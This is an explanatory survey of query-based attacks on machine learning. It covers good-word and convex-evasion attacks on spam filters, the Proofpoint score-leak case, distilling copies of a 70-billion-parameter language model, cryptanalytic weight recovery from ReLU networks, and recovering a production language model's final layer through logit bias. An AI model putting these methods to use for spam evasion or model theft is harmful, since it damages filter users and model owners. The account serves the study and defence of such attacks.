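| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

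The disguises were better than the theory guarantees. In every row, at least half had a cost within 17% of the lowest possible, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. However, the attack took many queries, with even the lowest count at about 9,000 test emails to disguise one message. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew something about email could use far fewer.

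The figures also exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attack never started. In these runs, swapping words in the body of the email never changed the verdict, probably because other features outweighed those words. Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer could usually solve this by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of messages.

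### Evading a filter without copying it

Copying a filter is harder than evading it, because a copy must match the filter's verdict on every message, while a spammer needs only one spam message that gets through. The difference is small for a linear filter, because the same few numbers describe its boundary everywhere. A curved boundary has a different shape in each region, and a spammer may need to learn only one region to evade the filter.

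In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang worked this out for a large family of filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it passes form a convex set. The family includes linear filters and detectors that pass everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour and block the rest.

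If the set of blocked messages is convex, a spammer can find close to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter without learning the whole boundary. Suppose that changes to all features count equally. The spammer takes the ideal message and tests every variant that moves a single feature up or down by an amount C, which makes 2D variants for D features. If one passes, the spammer has a disguise with a total change of C. If the filter blocks them all, convexity means that it also blocks every message between them, including every message with a total change below C. The spammer can therefore use binary search to bring C close to the minimum.

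Published methods need fewer queries. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues report in *Classifier Evasion* that on the order of L + D√L queries are enough to evade a filter whose blocked set is convex, where D is the number of features, L is the logarithm of 1/ε, and ε is the allowed excess over the minimum cost. They also report that copying a linear classifier takes the same order of queries as evading it, but that copying is strictly harder than evasion for convex-inducing classifiers in general.

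An attack that counts as efficient in this theory can still need too many queries to be practical. When the set of messages that pass the filter is convex, the best method known in 2010 took on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, or about 10 billion for 100 features. The results also assume that the spammer can produce a message with any combination of features, but Nelson and colleagues point out that some combinations may not correspond to any real email.

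### Good words

An attacker who makes thousands of queries gains more from a list of words that helps every message than from a disguise for one. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent-looking text, and in 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, tested how well a systematic version would work. According to the BBC's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. Whenever a message got through, he used it to train an "evil" filter, which helped him choose better words.

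This method works only if some of the random additions get the message through. If the original is so obviously spam that every version fails, the attacker learns very little. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, solved this by first finding a message that the filter only just blocks. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and swaps in words from a spam message until the verdict changes, then adds dictionary words to this borderline message, one at a time. If the message passes, the added word is a "good word", one that the filter associates with legitimate mail.

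A longer version of the attack also ranks the words. The attacker adds a spammy word to the borderline message and tests which good words can still get it past the filter. Any good word that succeeds must outweigh the spammy word. Repeating this with different spammy words identifies the strongest good words.

Lowd and Meek compared these active attacks with passive ones, in which the spammer gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding common English words worked, but getting half of the blocked spam through took 845 to 2,110 of them. The best passive method chose words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam.

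| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Lowd and Meek estimated these word counts from the filters' weights. Each is the number of words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam past a filter. The passive figures make the attack look easier than it would be, because each uses the list that worked best against that filter, and a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, but the attack needed 735 of them against maximum entropy. Words from Usenet, an early online discussion system, worked best against maximum entropy, but the attack needed 257 of them against naive Bayes.

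The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam when both wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail. It was also much easier to beat with queries, because it gave some words large negative weights. Shrinking those weights made an attacker need 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

The number of queries worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

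### Where a spammer gets feedback

The active attacks all assume that the spammer can see the verdict. This is easy with a public webmail service, where anyone can open a test account. Many tests may arouse suspicion, and Nelson and colleagues mention that attackers respond by opening several accounts or sending more slowly.

A company's filter is harder to test because an outsider usually can't create a mailbox behind it. The spammer may get no reply whether a message is blocked or delivered. They then need an accomplice inside the company, a compromised account, or some accidental source of feedback.

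MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2019 exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security, a security firm. They noticed that an email filter, Proofpoint Email Protection, accidentally revealed its model's scores in email headers, the technical lines that accompany a message. They sent many emails through the system, collected the scores, and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in each message. The score they trained it to predict generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages.

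The researchers then used the copy to find words that raised or lowered the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. According to MITRE ATLAS, they used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system and bypassed it. The attack resembles Lowd and Meek's good word attack, except that the researchers could see scores.

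The finding is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) says the problem affected Proofpoint Email Protection through 8 September 2019. It describes delivering malicious emails as the attacker's goal but does not say that any attacker achieved it.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) confirms that all versions of Email Protection were affected but rates the severity low. The company says the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam. It adds that the vast majority of its customers also used a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. An outsider could see the scores only if a mail server behind Proofpoint's accepted a message to an invalid address and returned it with the headers attached. Proofpoint recommended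 rejecting such messages before they reached that server, and said customers could also remove the scores from the headers.

The two accounts disagree about how much the attack achieved. Neither gives the number of emails the researchers sent, the copy's fidelity, or the share of disguised messages that reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that outsiders can copy part of a commercial filter if it leaks scores, but weaker evidence that copying one component is enough to evade the whole product. It doesn't show what the researchers could have done with verdicts alone.

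### Filters that change

The theory of evasion generally treats the filter as fixed, an assumption that *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) states explicitly. Real filters change, and one verdict from an updated filter can send a line search into the wrong half of the interval. Proofpoint says it updates its spam rules every five minutes. A spammer who sent one test every ten seconds would get only 30 answers between updates, though a single update might leave most verdicts unchanged.

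Good words also lose their effect when the filter is retrained. In Lowd and Meek's tests, words from the quicker active attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maximum entropy. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, including disguised spam, and gave these extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not the spammer added good words. The test covered one round of attack and retraining. A spammer could look for new words afterwards, and Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that the filter can be retrained faster.

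An attacker can also exploit retraining. If a filter learns from the messages it receives, the attacker's queries become part of its training data. Nelson and colleagues note that if the filter labelled all these queries as spam, it could learn to block legitimate mail, because many of the queries look legitimate, and this would itself be a successful attack.

Verdicts are harder to interpret if the filter also considers the sender's reputation, because a test from a new account then measures both the words and the account. A series of suspicious tests could lower the account's reputation, so that the same words pass at first and fail later. A copy based on those tests might also be wrong about messages from other senders. In some runs, Lowd and Meek's attack never got started. Their filters used some features from message headers, and changing words in the body was sometimes not enough to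 alter the verdict. Sender reputation could interfere in a similar way.

Personal filters reduce the value of a successful attack. Graham-Cumming used 10,000 messages to learn which words, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", would help spam get past his own filter. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a 2004 discussion on a Python mailing list, remarked that neither word would have helped with his. In the same discussion, Becker (2004) quotes Tim Peters's explanation that a spammer without access to someone's training data has to deduce which words that person's filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. Sending thousands of test messages per victim to do this makes no sense for bulk advertising, though it might for an attack on one valuable target.

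An attacker can also guess a person's good words without querying the filter. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, reported collecting uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. About 40% of them were purely good words for his filter. The method was less effective than his 10,000 messages.

He blamed the weakness on filters that accept a good word wherever it appears in a message. A filter built on a language model, a neural network that takes account of context, doesn't give each word a fixed weight. "Meeting" might help in an invitation from a colleague but do nothing in an advertisement for pills, so a list of good words would probably transfer less well from one message to another. A handful of boundary points would not be enough to reconstruct such a filter either, so an attacker would have to train a copy on its answers. Neither Lowd and Meek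 nor Tramèr and colleagues tested such a filter, so their query counts cannot be applied to it.

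## How many queries does it take to copy a neural network?

An attacker can copy a neural network either by training a new network on the target's answers or by recovering the target's own weights, which involves finding the inputs at which its neurons switch on. A newly trained network behaves similarly to the target but has different weights. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model with 1,000 queries, but needed about 300 million queries to recover most of the weights of a network with fewer than 7,000 parameters.

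### Training on the target's answers

The attacker sends n inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy g to give the same answers as the target f. If the target returns probabilities, the usual measure of mismatch, or loss, is the cross-entropy

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c f_c(xᵢ) ln g_c(xᵢ),

where f_c(xᵢ) and g_c(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the target and the copy give to class c for input xᵢ. Training adjusts the copy's weights to make L smaller. The general name for training one model on another's outputs is distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Probabilities used as training targets are known as soft labels.

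Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 0.9 probability of being spam. If the copy gives it 0.6, the loss on that message is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.55. The loss falls to 0.33 if the copy gives 0.9 and rises to 0.47 if it gives 0.99, so training pulls the copy towards the filter's exact score. If the filter returns only "spam", the loss is −ln g, where g is the copy's probability of spam, and it keeps falling as g approaches 1. A message that the filter scored at 0.55 would also push the copy towards 1, although that score is barely above one half.

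When a language model returns only text, the copy learns to predict each word of the target's response from the prompt and the words before it. A 200-word response therefore supplies about 200 training examples, which is one reason an attacker can learn a lot about a text model from few queries.

### Choosing the queries

Inputs that resemble the target's real traffic usually work best, but an attacker may not have many. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues started with a small set of inputs and generated the rest. They trained a rough copy, nudged each input in the direction that changed the copy's answer fastest, sent the new inputs to the target, and trained the copy again on the answers. They wanted to use the copy to find inputs that would fool the target, so it only had to match the target's decision boundary.

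In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz queried the target with ordinary photographs that did not have to come from its own subject. A classifier of bird species will still assign probabilities to a photograph of a car, and its pattern of wrong guesses reveals something about the features it has learned. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues queried text models with even nonsensical strings of words.

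In active learning, such as Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining, the attacker uses the current copy to choose each new batch of queries. A poor early copy can therefore lead the attacker to query the wrong inputs.

Krishna and colleagues also started their copies from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text. Suppose such a model turns every email into a list of 768 numbers that summarise its content. If a weighted sum of those numbers can tell spam from wanted mail, the attacker has only 769 unknowns to fit, which are the 768 weights and a threshold. A network that starts from random weights would have to learn from the target's answers that "prize" and "jackpot" are related, as well as how the filter treats them.

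A pretrained text model helps much less with tables of numbers, because the seventh column may hold people's ages in one table and shares' trading volumes in another. But networks for such data, such as the census-data network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, can be small enough to copy without a pretrained model.

### A thousand queries to a language model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of training a copy under the same conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each copy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same family with 8 billion parameters. Each attack used 1,000 queries and saw only the target's text output. The accuracy figures are averages over six sets of test questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. Similarity measures how close the copy's open-ended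 answers are to the target's. Unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1.

| Attack | What the copy learns from | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full responses | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pairs of responses, the target's preferred to the copy's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer itself, with the rest of the response removed | 61.05% | 0.073 |
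| QEDKS | Full responses to generated and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | The copy's own attempts, compared with the target's responses | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | A second network's judgement of whose response is whose | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, did about as well as any. Model Leeching was nearly as accurate but had the lowest similarity to the target, probably because it discarded the wording of the responses. An attacker who wants to predict the target's outputs should keep the full responses, though this may not matter to one who wants correct answers.

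These results are weaker evidence of theft than they look. The main comparison omits both the target's accuracy and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy before the attack. That model could already answer many of the questions, so the 1,000 queries don't account for all of its 61%.

More queries didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues also tested four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, SODA's rose slightly, and the other two methods became less accurate. At 10,000 queries, SeqKD and SODA also produced responses much less like the target's. The training settings may be partly responsible, because training for longer on another model's answers can damage abilities that the copy started with. There is no single number of queries at which a copy of a language model is complete. The large distillation campaigns of 2026, discussed under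 query limits, used this general method at a much greater scale.

### How a kink reveals a neuron

Recovering the weights requires a different approach. Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU. The neuron is on if the sum, including the bias, is positive and off if it is negative.

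As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function of its input, like the models that Tramèr and colleagues solved with algebra. When a neuron switches, the network becomes a different linear function. Its output is therefore piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Along a straight line through the input space, each crease appears as a kink, where the slope suddenly changes.

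Take an invented forecaster with two inputs and one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 × ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 1) + 0.3.

The attacker knows the form but none of the numbers. Keeping x₂ at 0, the attacker queries x₁ = 0, 0.25, 1 and 2, and gets 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.8. The first two answers lie on a flat line at 0.3. The last two lie on a line with slope 1, which meets the flat one at x₁ = 0.5. Because there is only one neuron, the kink must be there, and the attacker doesn't need a binary search to find it.

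The attacker then steps 0.1 forwards and backwards from the kink in several directions. For each direction, the attacker adds the two new outputs, subtracts twice the output at the kink, which is 0.3, and divides by 0.1 to get the change of slope.

| Direction of the step | Output forwards | Output backwards | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
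| x₁ and x₂ together | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

The weight of x₂ must be twice as large in magnitude as the weight of x₁. If both weights had the same sign, stepping along both inputs together would change the slope by 1 + 2 = 3. The change was 1, so the weights have opposite signs and are proportional to either (1, −2) or (−1, 2).

In this example the attacker can tell which side of the kink the neuron is on, because the output is flat on the side where it is off. In a larger network, other neurons are on at the same time, so neither side is flat. The kink doesn't show which side is which, because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) differ only by the linear term t. The scale of the neuron's weights is also unknown, but the attacker doesn't need it to reproduce the output. The copy ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5) + 0.3 has half the neuron's original weights and gives the same output everywhere.

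### From one hidden layer to several

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares this kind of attack to breaking a cipher. The attacker chooses inputs, observes how small changes to them affect the output, and works out the network's secret parameters one layer at a time. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network.

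They assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can send any real numbers as input, and receives the raw output, which the target computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Under similar conditions, Jagielski and colleagues had already recovered networks with one hidden layer, but with large errors.

| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest error in a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
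| 784 inputs, 32 neurons | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 0.31 |
| 784 inputs, 32 neurons | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 602,000 | 0.0000000008 |
| 784 inputs, 128 neurons | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 0.29 |
| 784 inputs, 128 neurons | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 0.0000000014 |
| 80 inputs, layers of 40 and 20 neurons | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 371,000 | 0.000000000001 |

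The largest of these networks took about 30 queries per parameter, and the one with two hidden layers took about 92. At Google's minimum price in 2016, three million queries would have cost about $1,500.

The main obstacle to going further was finding each neuron's sign. Carlini and colleagues generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2²⁵⁶ for a layer of 256 neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) found a way to test neurons individually. The attacker starts at a neuron's kink and makes a small change to the input, chosen to affect that neuron much more than the others. ReLU lets the change pass through the neuron to the output only if the change turns the neuron on. The attacker therefore tries opposite changes to see which moves the output more, and repeats the test at about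 200 points because the other neurons' effects sometimes give the wrong result.

They took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer to recover the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million weights. That was a large improvement, but the experiment started with each neuron's weights already known up to sign, and nobody had yet recovered those weights from the deeper layers of such a network.

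### Why depth makes it harder

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains why earlier attacks stalled after the third hidden layer. At a kink of a layer-4 neuron, some layer-3 neurons are switched off and contribute nothing, so the attacker can't learn the weights attached to them from that kink. The attacker has to find several kinks of the same neuron, with different layer-3 neurons on, and combine the partial results. Kinks from layers 5 and beyond can also look like kinks from layer 4, and an attacker who mixes them up gets the wrong weights.

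With remedies for both problems, they recovered most of a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons. They used about 182 million queries to find the weights up to sign and another 114 million to find the signs, or about 44,000 queries for each of the network's 6,793 parameters. At Google's 2016 price, the queries would have cost almost $150,000, though the computation took less than two hours.

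The attack recovered 99.68% of the weights that could affect the output within the tested range of inputs, but the missing weights affected about 25% of inputs. One missing weight in the seventh layer affected 11%. The percentage of weights recovered overstates the attack's success because most of the parameters are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. This method cannot recover some weights however many queries the attacker makes, because every kink of the neuron they feed into lies where the previous neuron is off.

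Making the layers 16 neurons wide stopped the full attack at layer 7, where it found only 12 of the 16 neurons and measured them imprecisely. Small errors in each layer had accumulated and made the next one harder to recover. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had trouble recovering deep layers even with privileged access to the target's gradients, internal activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest network, they recovered no neurons with ReLU and 51 to 57 with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

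### Recovering weights from labels

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes, so they can detect a kink only where it meets the decision boundary. The boundary is straight within each flat piece of the network and usually bends where it crosses a kink. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) follow the boundary until it bends, then use the change of direction to work out the weights of the neuron that caused the bend.

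They tested the method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The previous label-only attack had handled at most four neurons. They recovered most weights to at least 18 binary digits. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours, and recovering the signs took 8.5 hours.

However, the experiment tested parts of the attack rather than a complete theft through a black box. The researchers attacked each layer assuming they already knew the earlier ones perfectly. They computed the direction of the boundary directly from the target, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate it with queries. The running time also excluded the step that groups the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks without further optimisation. They left a full black-box version to future work.

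*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the number of queries the method needs can grow exponentially with the network's depth, because an attacker may almost never see some neurons switch. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) nevertheless reports complete attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The targets were trained to recognise digits and clothing, which random inputs don't resemble, so this result doesn't show how well the copies match the targets on real pictures.

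Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, may be easier to copy in one respect, because their weights reveal part of the layout. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, no longer assume that the attacker knows the layout. A neuron that takes its input from a 5 × 5 patch has zero weight everywhere else, so the attacker can work out the size of the patch from the pattern of zeros. They recovered one small network with two convolutional layers in less than three minutes, using about 1.5 million queries.

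### Precision and larger networks

All these attacks depend on differences between nearly equal numbers. In the one-neuron example, a step of 0.1 was safe because no other kink was nearby. A large network has so many kinks that the attacker may need a step of 0.001 or less. The change of slope along x₁ would then produce a difference of only 0.001 in the outputs. Near 0.3, the 16-bit numbers that many deployed models use are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding could produce an error almost half as large as the 0.001 difference. The gaps between 64-bit numbers are trillions of times smaller.

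*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by using all of a network's outputs together instead of one at a time, and reports better estimates at 64, 32 and 16 bits. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) still describes the efficient black-box attacks as limited to high-precision models and relatively small or simple networks. It concludes that those attacks don't apply to its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that compute in 16 bits.

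*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a variant of ReLU that learns its own slope for negative numbers but still has a kink. Many language models instead use smooth functions, which have no kinks to find. An attacker who can send only text also can't change an input by 0.001, because there is nothing between one word and the next. This would also protect a neural spam filter whose inputs are words, whatever function its neurons use.

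### The last layer of a language model

The final layer of a language model is easier to recover than the others because it produces the output by a single multiplication. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final layer of models OpenAI was selling access to.

A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to produce z = Wh, which contains one raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the scores can't vary independently.

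Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its logits are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. Three prompts might give the logits (2, 1, 3), (−1, 4, 3) and (5, −3, 2). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so every output lies on the same plane, however many prompts the attacker sends. A plane has two dimensions, so the attacker can infer that the hidden width is 2.

For a real model, the attacker collects more than d logit vectors and computes how many are linearly independent. Apart from rounding errors, this number stops growing at d, so the attacker learns the hidden width. The calculation also gives the subspace that contains all the outputs, and therefore W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible d × d matrix. This ambiguity is unavoidable because replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h leaves every logit unchanged for any invertible matrix G.

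The services returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not all the logits, but customers could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the scores of other tokens so that these appeared in the results, then used their log-probabilities to reconstruct the missing logits.

For a model with a hidden width of 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the width takes about a million scores, from just over 1,000 tokens on each of just over 1,000 prompts. Recovering the whole final layer takes about 50 million. The researchers recovered the full final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, and the query fees were small because the prompts were short. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the width and only estimated the cost of recovering the rest of the layer. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google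 changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The method recovers only the final layer. The hidden vector comes from many earlier layers with nonlinear steps between them, and the attacker knows it only up to the unknown matrix G. The attacker can't answer prompts with the final layer alone, though its width is a trade secret the provider may have wanted to keep.

### Which method suits which attacker

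A thief who wants a model that does the same job has little reason to recover the target's weights. Training a copy works whether the target returns text, labels or scores, doesn't require knowledge of its design, and can start from a free pretrained model. Training a copy also suits a spammer, but more of the queries should be near the filter's boundary, where disguised messages will be.

Training a copy is a poor way to get an identical model, because two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights. The copies may disagree on inputs unlike any the attacker queried. Weight recovery can match the target on unusual inputs as well as typical ones, which matters to an attacker who plans to search the copy for rare weaknesses. So far, weight recovery has worked using only black-box queries on small networks or on a single layer of a large one. The million-parameter results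 relied on information that a real attacker would have to obtain.

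## Could a stock-prediction model be stolen this way, and what would the copy be worth?

A thief can copy a stock-prediction model through queries only if outsiders can query it. A company that sells forecasts has to send them to its customers, but a trading firm that keeps its model private reveals only its trades.

### What an outsider can see

| Source of answers | Can the attacker choose the inputs? | What the attacker gets |
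|---|---|---|
| Forecasts sold through an API | Yes, if customers supply the features. If they supply only a ticker symbol, they choose just the share and the time | Usually a number, perhaps to several decimal places |
| Signal service with one prediction a day | No | A number, a rating, or "buy" or "sell" |
| Private model of a trading firm | No, except by changing the market itself | Orders, mixed with everyone else's |

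If customers supply the features, the methods described above apply directly, as they did to the invented three-feature forecaster and BigML's Bitcoin-price tree.

A service that publishes one prediction per share each trading day produces only about 250 predictions a year for one share. But if it applies the same model to 500 shares, a subscriber can record about 125,000. The first day's 500 predictions might be enough to copy a linear model with 50 known features, provided the features vary independently from share to share.

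The private model is the hardest to copy. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) describe trading systems in which one stage predicts the price and a second decides what to buy or sell after allowing for costs, delays and regulations. Such a system may also split a large purchase into many small ones over a day. Outsiders see only the orders, and the exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell, called the order book, adds together many traders' orders at each price.

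Some services return a decision instead of a forecast, such as which shares to buy with a fixed budget. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) prove in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* that, under certain conditions, decisions alone are enough to recover a linear model up to scale, meaning that every forecast may be too large or too small by the same factor. Suppose a service can afford only one of two equally priced shares. If it switches from the first to the second as the attacker raises one feature, the two forecasts must be equal at the switching point, which gives the attacker an equation, much as a spam filter's boundary does. Without the shared budget, the service could decide on each share separately, and the attacker would learn which forecasts were positive but not how their sizes compared.

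The proof assumes the attacker can choose any input. Elmachtoub and colleagues give portfolio choice as an example, but they ran their tests on synthetic problems and video recommendations.

### Why forecasters are different

An attacker may know what data a forecaster uses but not which features are computed from it. The price models in *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) start from 25 one-minute records of five numbers each. Before the model runs, a separate step turns those 125 numbers into 17 features, such as the price trend over each five minutes. An attacker who didn't know about this step would need a more flexible copy and more answers from the original model to train it.

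Many forecasters also use a long series of past readings. Goldblum and colleagues' models take one minute of order-book data at 100 readings a second, or 6,000 numbers. A linear forecaster with that input would have 6,001 unknowns, so an attacker would need 6,001 answers to solve for them. At one answer a day for one share, that would take about 24 years. In practice the attacker might need fewer answers, because neighbouring readings are almost identical and their separate weights hardly matter.

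Recurrent neural networks process a history one step at a time and carry a summary of the earlier steps forward. If the customer sends the whole history with each query, the model can be treated as one that takes a long input. But if the service stores the summary between queries, the same query can get a different answer the second time. A line search could then fail, because each query would change the summary used for the next.

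An attacker who can't choose the inputs must also wait for the market to supply them. Answers from a calm year contain almost no information about what the model would forecast in a crash. Waiting is a bigger problem if the owner retrains the model, because equations from before and after retraining describe different parameters. With monthly retraining, a daily signal gives the attacker only about 21 answers per share for each version.

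The form of the answers, however, helps the attacker. A forecast between −1.00% and +1.00%, in steps of 0.01, has 201 possible values and can carry up to 7.7 bits of information, compared with one bit for "buy" or "sell". Market noise makes returns very hard to predict, but the attacker only has to predict the model's forecasts, which usually follow exactly from its inputs.

### Experiments on time series

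A common measure for numerical predictions is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the actual value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the actual values. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Replacing the actual values with the target's outputs turns R² into a measure of fidelity, which is how *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses it in an extraction test with 500 queries.

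In *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) copied a model that forecast air quality. The target was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. It used 72 hourly readings of six quantities, including temperature and nitrogen dioxide, to predict the next hour's readings. After training on ten months of data from 2004, it reached an R² of 0.899 on data from 2005. A copy trained on three months of data and the target's answers reached 0.872.

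These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. The attacker also started with a large advantage, because its three months of data came from the target's own training set and included the correct answers, since the correct forecast for any hour is the next reading. Takemura and colleagues first trained the copy on those readings, then trained it again with an extra penalty that applied unless its error was smaller than the target's by a set margin. The second round generally improved the copy, but helped little when the attacker's data ran from July to September and the first round had gone badly.

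Anyone can also look up for free what a share did the next day, so a thief could train a model on real returns without querying anybody. The target model's answers are worth collecting only if it captures a pattern that the thief would otherwise miss. That could easily happen, because a good forecast may be a much less noisy guide to the pattern than the returns themselves.

The thief must also choose a design for the copy. Zhao and colleagues report that matching the target's architecture becomes critical for complex models. Takemura and colleagues found something similar when copying an LSTM that recognises handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. A simpler recurrent network needed 1,375 training images to reach about 90% accuracy, while an LSTM needed 500. Later tests on recurrent or financial forecasters seem to be scarce, so it is unclear how well these results apply to a real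 price model.

### Inferring a strategy from orders

An outsider who sees only a trader's orders can try inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward, such as profit minus a penalty for risk, and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the inverse version, the outsider starts with the trader's orders and looks for a reward that would explain them.

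*Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) applies this idea to an outside observer trying to infer expert traders' objectives. It models a simplified order book as a Markov decision process, made up of a set of market states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between states. *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book* (2019) is a follow-up.

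One common version of the method assumes that a trader in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the trader expects from taking that action. Suppose a trader in one state buys 73% of the time and waits 27%. The observer infers that Q is higher for buying by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

That number doesn't show why the trader bought. The trader may have forecast a rise, needed to replace shares sold earlier, or been carrying out a client's order. Even a correct reward describes only what the trader wants, and a working copy would also need the trader's forecasts. The observer must also know what information the trader had at the time and which orders were the trader's. A broker might know who placed each order, but the public order book doesn't show it.

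### What a copy would be worth

Suppose a price model is as complex as BigML's Bitcoin tree, which took 7,390 queries to copy, and the service allows 100 queries a day. Collecting the answers would take 74 days. Suppose also that the owner never retrains the model and that its daily profit halves every 30 days as the market changes. By the time the copy is ready, the daily profit will have fallen to 2^(−74/30), or about 18%, of its original level.

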